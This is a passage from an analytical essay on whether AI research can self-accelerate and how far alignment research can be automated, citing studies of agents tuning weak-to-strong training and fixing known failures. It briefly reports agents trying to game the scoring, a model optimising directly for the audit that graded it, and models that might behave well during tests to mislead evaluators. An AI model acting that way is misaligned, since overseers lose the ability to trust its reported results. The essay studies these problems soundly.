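Tadepalli builds a fuller model of this problem. Standard models measure research in interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks that AI either can or can't do. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output can't exceed

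L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a shortage in another. At σ = 0, this is Brooks's bound. A human share of a tenth then limits the gain to 10x, but at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 the limit is about 370x.

In this model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to take over tasks fast enough to keep raising the limit, and to become efficient enough to supply the labour. Automating more tasks without better efficiency only spreads the same chips over more work.

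Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking by combining METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. Each doubling in that length automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45 for capability. An explosion needs a return above 1. The return for efficiency is 1.07, as shown in the table of estimates.

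An explosion occurs in 49% of simulations that draw each input from the range of published evidence. Tadepalli says this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, because the evidence is too noisy to support such an estimate. Efficiency is the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

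These results probably understate how much of an obstacle human work is. Tadepalli assumes that AI takes over short tasks before long ones, but choosing a research question may take only an afternoon, and models have improved least at it. If people still have to do a few such tasks, AI's ability to complete longer coding projects won't change that, and the human share of the work will stop shrinking.

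### A threshold for each point of capability

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the same question in terms of something outsiders can track. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- the return to research, which they put at 1, because algorithms and research inputs have both improved or grown about threefold a year
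- the proportional increase in research effort from one extra ECI point, which is what they want to know
- the ECI points gained when algorithms become e (about 2.7) times as efficient, which they put at 6.5

Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product is greater than 1, so one ECI point has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or 0.154. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

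The threshold is the doubling argument expressed in different units. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If each point adds 0.154 to the natural log of research effort, 4.5 points double that effort. When the return to research is 1, this is exactly the increase in effort that the next doubling of efficiency needs.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI was speeding up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff estimated that AI was making them four times as productive. This gives (ln 4)/16, or about 0.09 per point, so a doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by only about 1.5. With chips and staff fixed, each doubling would take about a third longer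 than the last.

The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it covers people's work rather than all research inputs. Both suggest that the true figure is below 0.09. However, that figure is an average over 16 points, and the recent value could be higher. If staff were only 1.2 times as productive after the first eight points, the last eight contributed 0.15 each, almost exactly the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising, and Chan and colleagues expect that newer systems are approaching the threshold.

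The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, rather than threefold, when training after the initial stage is included. That rate would raise the return to research to 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 0.07, so 0.09 would already be enough. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing that much faster, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The calculation therefore doesn't settle whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but it does show which measurements would.

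Forecasts in this debate often concern different premises. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without help. This forecast is about automation and could come true even if r is below 1. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median 20% chance, and experienced forecasters 8%, that growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would triple by 2029. These forecasts of acceleration are much lower, but they are also older.

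### Taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI develops as it takes over research. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, its forecasts for the period after agents fully automate coding depend heavily on how fast research taste improves as effective compute grows. With better taste, the same experiments lead to better algorithms, which then produce AI models with better taste.

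If this loop is strong enough, research could keep accelerating through improvements in taste alone, even with a fixed amount of experimental compute. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

The important parameter is how many ECI points it takes to double taste. Until recently, forecasters had to guess it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, puts it at about 8 in his August 2026 settings. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier in *TasteVal* has doubled every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025.

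Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, by Cunningham and colleagues' conversion. If taste doubles every 8 points, this gain improves it by a factor of about 1.5. If taste doubles every 4.6 points, the same gain almost doubles it. In that case, taste alone nearly sustains the loop if the return to research is 1.

Jaffe and Sherburn put their figure into the AI Futures Model and ran 10,000 simulations:

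| | Kokotajlo's settings | With *TasteVal*'s trend |
|---|---|---|
| Share of simulations with a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

### Adding taste to the economic model

Cunningham and colleagues left taste for future work, so Jaffe and Sherburn added it to their model. A doubling every 4.6 points makes experimental compute go 0.151 further per point. Let E be the share of research spending that pays for experiments and K the share that pays for running AI researchers. Progress is then self-sustaining if

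0.151E + γK > 0.154

where γ is the extra research that a given amount of AI researchers' computing power does for each ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues put γ between 0.15 and 0.3.

Suppose a company has no human researchers and spends 60% on experiments and 40% on AI researchers. With γ in the middle of its range, the left side is 0.18, so progress is self-sustaining. If a third of spending instead goes to human researchers, 40% to experiments and 27% to AI researchers, the left side drops to 0.12 and progress is no longer self-sustaining. With a third of spending on human researchers, no value of γ in the range is high enough to sustain progress once experiments take more than about 30%.

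Actual spending looks less favorable to the loop than this example. If compute takes two-thirds of research spending and OpenAI's use of compute in 2024 is typical, experiments account for about 60% of that spending. In this model, taste can therefore sustain an explosion only once almost none of the research budget goes to people.

Several assumptions favour the dramatic results. The most obvious is the trend, which covers less than a year of models. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. The *TasteVal* data are therefore compatible with the original forecast.

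Jaffe and Sherburn also assume that the parts of taste they didn't measure, especially choosing problems, improve as fast as the parts they did. The evidence on choosing problems is weak, but it suggests slower improvement. If so, they say, their forecasts are upper bounds.

The models' final scores have improved much more slowly than their compute multipliers. A company at the frontier wants results that nobody has reached before, so the trend in final scores may be the better guide. Growth in the multipliers might also slow as models run out of known methods to combine.

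Other evidence supports using the trend. The older and the newer model lost similar shares of their efficiency when they weren't given the scoring rule, which suggests that messier problems may lower the level of taste without changing its growth rate. Frontier companies also run many experiments at once, and Jaffe and Sherburn think taste probably grows faster in that setting than in their one-at-a-time tests, though nobody has checked this.

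### Problems from the outside world

Even if AI research accelerates, it may not produce AI that is good at everything else. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of those problems, and that most problems can come only from slow contact with the world. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A data centre that improved its models against its own benchmarks would seem to approach superintelligence while only getting better at the benchmarks.

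The argument starts from a difference in training data. Code on the internet is a record of programmers doing their work, but for most other jobs the internet has only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A model can write well about the board game Dominion and still play it badly. More efficient learning wouldn't help with a task that has no data.

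AI researchers could try to simulate the missing experience, but they would need to know whether the simulation was right. Automatic checks can be wrong even in programming. Reed notes that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on the benchmark SWE-bench. Some information also doesn't exist until people act. Nobody knows which product customers will prefer until they choose, so no simulator can contain the answer. In Brooks's terms, what customers want is part of the essential difficulty of building the product, so even a perfect tool wouldn't supply it.

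Cunningham and colleagues have the best reply, though they don't address Reed. They separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Their condition for acceleration includes only the narrow capabilities, so AI research could speed up dramatically while progress in managing companies or negotiating treaties stayed slow. An explosion could therefore still happen if the objection is right, but what it produced would be more limited. Chan and colleagues add that AI research generates much of its own feedback, since agents can make a change, run a test and see whether it helped. They expect subjects such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive evidence.

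The narrow loop might also lead to broader skills. An automated laboratory could invent a method for learning from very little experience, and an AI using it could pick up other skills soon after deployment. Reed doubts this, arguing that researchers couldn't tell which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test them on. This seems too strong, because researchers could at least test a method on games, languages and scientific fields that weren't used to develop it. Success there would be some evidence, though imperfect, that an AI using the method could learn to run a company.

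The objection is more damaging if data also limits the narrow loop. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Reed cites this argument, and so do Cunningham and colleagues. If he is right, part of the improvement counted in estimates of r came from better text and hand-built exercises, and agents would have to produce these themselves for r to stay high. They can do this for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028.

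Reed accepts that superintelligence is possible, but expects it to come from companies deploying AI throughout the economy and learning from the results. That would also be a feedback loop, because revenue pays for more chips and data. But customer adoption and construction would limit its speed, so outsiders would have much more time to see it coming.

### One bottleneck after another

When part of a process is automated, the slowest remaining part limits further gains. By Brooks's bound, if AI can't improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training a model, improving everything else can at most halve the total. Some improvements also have their own limits. For example, a GPU program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

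Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates while agents work through the problems they are good at, then stalls at the next bottleneck. An outside observer could mistake a spurt for the start of an intelligence explosion, because all the measurements would be rising together.

The usual reply is that the next bottleneck also becomes a target for automation. This happened with experiment design, which became more important once agents could write the code. Within about a year, models overtook the experts at it on *TasteVal*'s tasks. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can cause an explosion despite bottlenecks, but they acknowledge that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow progress.

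Some delays don't depend on anyone's skill, such as the time it takes to train a model. The largest training runs can take three months or more, and a new generation of models can't help with research until its training ends. If every doubling of software needed such a run, each doubling would take at least three months. With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, this minimum would matter only from the thirteenth doubling, when software was about 4,000 times better. With r = 1.89, it would matter from the sixth, after a 32-fold improvement. Companies can also keep improving a model after its main training run, or train the next one more efficiently, but it's unclear how much either would reduce the minimum.

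## What the distinction implies for automating alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, such as by not deceiving users or helping with dangerous requests. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to automate it. If AI speeds up capabilities research, which makes systems more powerful, while safety work still depends on humans, who are slow and scarce, he expects the humans to run out of time. AI agents already do some alignment research well, but mostly on problems where people have defined a score that measures success.

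### Three kinds of alignment work

Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge its results:

| Kind of work | Example | How people judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments with a score | Reduce how often a model gives in to a user's false claim | A benchmark |
| Experiments without a score | Make a model deceptive on purpose and study whether safety training removes the deception | Interpretation and further experiments |
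| Conceptual work | Work out what dangers to expect from AI that nobody has built yet | Thinking and argument |

Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research is like ordinary science, in which people ask whether an experiment was well run and what its results mean. Conceptual work is closer to philosophy. Some conceptual questions have become empirical. Hypotheses about deceptive AI, for example, once rested on argument alone but became testable as models improved.

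All alignment research includes some accidental work, such as writing training code and repairing broken software, but most of this work is in experiments. Conceptual research involves hardly any code, so a tool that only writes code helps little with it.

Suppose a team wants to make a model less sycophantic, meaning less likely to tell users what they want to hear. Deciding what counts as sycophancy is essential work. A model that praises a hopeless business plan is clearly flattering its user, but one that goes easy on a child's poem may be doing what a good teacher would. The team also needs a test that predicts how the model will treat real users. Such a test is harder to build if the model can recognise tests and behaves better during them. Finding out how the model really behaves is also essential, although better instruments could make it less work.

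### Weak models teaching strong ones

People may one day have to train AI systems smarter than themselves, and they will then often misjudge the systems' answers. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on a small version of this problem. A language model with half a billion parameters stood in for the people, and one with 4 billion for the smarter system. The weak model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the agents had to find a training method that made the strong model better than the weak one. In the main task, the models predicted which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

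The measure of success was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − teacher's performance) / (ceiling − teacher's performance)

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has a PGR of 0.23, and one that is right 79.4% of the time has a PGR of 0.97.

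Those were the best human and agent results. For the human baseline, two of the authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on labels the weak model was confident about. The agents were nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each in its own isolated environment. They shared findings on a forum, exchanged code, and submitted predictions to a server that held the correct labels and returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 within five days, using about 800 agent-hours and $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

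The comparison favours the agents in three ways. They could invent new methods, while the two people tuned existing ones. The people worked about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days, which is a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so they could keep whichever methods happened to do well on the test questions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set more like a validation set.

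The human baseline also seems to have left out some easy improvements. One of the agents' methods trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher labeled most confidently, then on all of them at half the learning rate. It scored 0.68, although it is close to a method the authors had tuned themselves. Other methods were less obvious, including one that scored 0.75 by keeping the examples whose labels best match how similar the examples are in the student's internal representations.

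Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that giving each agent a different starting point, even a vague one, helped a lot. One hint was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's inner workings, and another was to change how much each training example counted. Without such hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human PGR.

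More detailed guidance made the agents' results worse. When the agents had to follow a fixed sequence of proposing, planning and coding, they rushed into full experiments instead of running small tests of their ideas first. Giving them a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance also led to worse results, partly because many ideas that sounded principled didn't work. Wen and colleagues saw these effects in development runs, which they did not repeat at full scale.

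The tests on other tasks are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents hadn't developed their methods on those tasks. The researchers could adjust settings but not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging code, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer on code.

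The researchers also adapted one method, which had scored 0.78 on the original task, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training system. The gain was half a point, which is within random variation. The method corrects the teacher's labels using the strong model's preferences, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences too crudely. The trial tested only one method and one way of measuring preferences, so it provides little evidence about how other methods would perform at that scale.

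The agents did one essential part of the work, inventing the training methods, and people did the other, turning a worry about future AI into a measurable score. A PGR score cannot show whether a small model's mistakes resemble those people would make when supervising a smarter system. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and suggests that the main bottleneck in alignment research could move from proposing ideas to evaluating them.

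### Ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on failures that occur in real models. The paper first appeared in August as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is more accurate because every failure in the main experiments already had public benchmarks.

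For each failure, five agents running Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model. A separate program then measured how much the method closed the gap between the model's score before training and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised a model's honesty rate from 60% to 92% would close 80% of the gap.

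Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored zero. This discouraged agents from solving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

| Failure | Gap closed by the best method | Hours to pass the best human idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the real goal) | 96% | 0.0 |
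| Deception (stating known falsehoods under pressure) | 82% | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 3.5 |
| Hallucination | 40% | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | No human ideas |
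| Sycophancy | 26% | 7.4 |

The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case to Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour. Methods that agents developed on a single benchmark did not generalise. In both this study and the weak-to-strong one, some agents tried to game the scoring, and the researchers excluded the attempts they caught.

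The human ideas came from 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had each published on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to write down a method, which Chen and colleagues then implemented. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people worked on, after 6.4 hours on average.

On deception, the comparison mainly measured how well each method had been refined. Anthropic reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best proposal from six researchers, which implies that the human proposal closed about 68% of the gap. Both methods had the same core idea, which was to train the model to answer under pressure as it would when answering honestly without pressure. They differed mainly in their refinements. The agents had made more than 150 attempts and learned from each score, while the researchers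 never saw a result.

Iteration matters even more when one failed benchmark can reduce the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed a check that the model hadn't lost other abilities. An agent that got a zero could find out which benchmark caused it and try again. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they note that the best of about 150 noisy scores tends to be too high. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

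Agents did about as well in 30 runs that began with a researcher's proposal as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. But all the agents had read the same literature, and they followed it closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published approach.

The check on other abilities was also fairly weak. In the appendix to *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Because the samples were small, a drop usually had to exceed 11 to 13 points to disqualify a method. A company would be unlikely to accept the measured losses in a product.

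In an early test on a more powerful system, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures in an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of training data and closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Its best set had only about 2,400 examples. But Sonnet 5 optimised directly for the ten-failure Petri audit that produced these numbers, so the result doesn't show that the model it trained was nearly as well aligned overall as the released one.

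Chen and colleagues also did not test whether their fixes persist after extensive further training on other tasks. They note that the strongest researchers at leading companies might have had better ideas than their human participants. A more basic limitation is that agents can't improve a score for a failure nobody has noticed.

### Choosing what to study

Deciding which research to do has no equivalent of PGR, so *TASTE* had to use people's preferences as the correct answers when measuring how well models judge research proposals. It started from 93 proposals by safety researchers, inferred the questions that might have prompted them, and had Opus 4.6 write 135 new proposals in answer to 45 questions.

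Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, raters' preferences matched 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement was 68% for judgments that raters were strongly confident about after discussion. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a confident rater's scores differed by at least two points. This filter raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

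Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases, one person had misread the proposal, which is an accidental difficulty that discussion can remove. More often, they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise (23%), or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). Those disagreements are part of the problem of choosing research.

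Fable 5 scored 60%, the highest of any model. With a margin of error of about ten points either way, that is only narrowly better than guessing. Other models scored as low as 41%. Thinking for longer helped Fable 5, which scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting.

Part of the models' weakness looks easy to fix. When two proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it, despite instructions not to. *TASTE* reports that Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions. Models might therefore close the gap with people fairly soon.

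Even a perfect score would show only that a model shared these researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. The benchmark also leaves out the pairs that people found hard to judge, and a research leader has to make hard choices like those too.

### Judging the output or the process

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways of evaluating work that has no score. People can examine the output, or they can examine the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate could check its chapters or find out who wrote it and how.

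The simplest way to judge AI research by its output is to read it the way one reads a colleague's paper. AI can help through methods called scalable oversight, such as breaking a hard judgment into easier ones or debating the work's merits in front of a human judge. Carlsmith doubts that these methods can extend human judgment indefinitely, since a crowd of untrained people couldn't assess a new result in string theory however cleverly someone divided up the task.

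Judging the process means asking whether a system that does good work where people can check it will also do good work where they can't. The evidence can come from testing its behaviour in many settings or from examining its internals. People usually have this kind of evidence about a human colleague, and know that the colleague is trying to do good research rather than just to please the reader. They have less evidence about AI, and a model with hidden aims could behave well during the tests to mislead them.

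Conceptual work is the hardest to evaluate because people can't check the output with an experiment or a proof. They can only think and argue about it, which in philosophy and politics has left disagreements unresolved for generations. Carlsmith finds today's models decent at philosophy, so he worries less about whether they can do such work than about whether people can reliably tell when they have done it well. In *TASTE*, experienced researchers barely agreed at first even about proposals for experiments, which supports his concern.

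His solution is to automate the experiments first. Agents as good as the best human researchers could run huge numbers of tests on scalable oversight and on how models generalise, and people could then use the improved methods to evaluate conceptual work. He is cautiously optimistic that building such agents won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test, though he expects superintelligence to require some. At every stage, somebody must also judge from the combined evidence whether a system is safe, which is partly conceptual work.

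### Is the essential share larger in alignment?

If essential work makes up a larger share of alignment research than of capabilities research, tools that remove accidental work will speed up alignment research less. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the best reasons to think the share is larger, though it doesn't use Brooks's terms. It divides research into crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy tasks, which don't, and argues that fuzzy tasks are more common in alignment.

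A capabilities team can train a model, run a benchmark and change the training. An alignment team most wants to know whether a powerful model would do serious harm if it had the chance, but nobody can safely give it that chance. The team has to study safer substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much it can infer from them. Better instruments would help, but some situations would still be too dangerous to create.

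Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose each of ten studies has an even chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. But if all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a wrong assumption would make them all miss the flaw, that chance rises to about 10%. Bowkis and colleagues expect hidden connections of this kind to be more common when copies of one model do the research.

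In most sciences, later work exposes mistaken conclusions, but in alignment, a mistaken conclusion that a system is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error.

These arguments show that the essential work in alignment is unusually hard to check and that mistakes in it could be unusually harmful. They are weaker evidence that this work takes up a larger share of researchers' time. Brooks's bound depends on that share, and nobody seems to have measured it. Much of what the agents did in the ten-failure study was the same training, testing and debugging that capabilities researchers do.

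Capabilities research has fuzzy goals too, such as helpfulness, and Carlsmith points out that it takes creativity and taste. But if a company chooses a bad measure of helpfulness, customers will probably complain. Developers get no such warning from a deceptive model, so hard-to-see failures seem a better reason than hard-to-specify goals to expect alignment research to be harder to automate.

The usual reply is that researchers can turn much of alignment into measurable problems. They have already done so for deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks, and have used PGR to measure part of the problem of supervising smarter systems. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would automatically build a realistic test for a newly discovered failure from a few examples. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as how well a model plans a research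 project.

This reply is right about known failures, where agents now improve scores faster and more cheaply than people. But someone has to build a good measure before the agents can start. In the ten-failure study, the researchers inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for each candidate benchmark. Agents could take over much of this work too, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a subtle flaw in a measure designed by agents would affect all the research that optimised for it.

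### If both kinds of research speed up

Suppose capabilities research and alignment research each take 12 months per generation of models and run side by side. Agents can do 90% of the capabilities work, and people do the rest at their present speed. In alignment, agents can do 90% of the work if researchers can make nearly everything measurable, but perhaps only 50% if they can't. Brooks's formula then gives the number of months each kind of research takes:

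| Agents' speed compared with people | Capabilities research | Alignment, 90% measurable | Alignment, 50% measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2x | 6.6 | 6.6 | 9.0 |
| 10x | 2.3 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 100x | 1.3 | 1.3 | 6.1 |

If 90% of alignment research is measurable, it keeps pace. People would still spend 1.2 months per generation on the other 10%, much of it looking for failures that nobody has listed yet. If agents were ten times as fast as they are, people would have to find these failures in 2.3 months, and some might take longer than that to appear. A company could then have excellent scores on tests for every known failure and still miss a new one.

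If only 50% of alignment work is measurable, a company with agents ten times as fast as people could hold back each generation until its alignment work is finished and still release one every 6.6 months, almost twice as fast as today. Or it could release one every 2.3 months with about a third of the alignment work done. With agents 100 times as fast, only about a fifth would be done in time. Faster agents would therefore leave more alignment work unfinished at each release, unless they could also take over some of the half that people do.

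More researchers would help if they could divide the work. To match the pace of capabilities research at 10x, the company would need about three and a half times as many people on the half of alignment research that humans do, and more if they spent time coordinating.

The table assumes that everyone knows when the alignment work is finished. If Bowkis and colleagues are right, this is its least safe assumption, because agents could produce a convincing but flawed case that a model is safe, and reviewers could miss the errors. The company would then appear to be in the 90% column and have no reason to wait, even though important work remained undone or wrong.

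Under Carlsmith's plan, people would do a smaller share of alignment research over time, as automated experiments gave them better ways to check the rest. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve the same evaluation problems, since they want agents that can do biology or devise business strategies. But Carlsmith worries that those solutions may come too late in an intelligence explosion. His plan therefore depends on companies slowing capabilities research if the methods for checking alignment work aren't ready.

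Even measurable alignment work may become slower. Chen and colleagues could try hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour to train and the failures showed up in short tests. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took five days to evaluate, five agents in parallel would need 150 days to try 150 methods. Capabilities researchers also have to test agents on long tasks, but they can often learn something from the first hour. The first day of a safety test may not reveal that a model will misbehave later.
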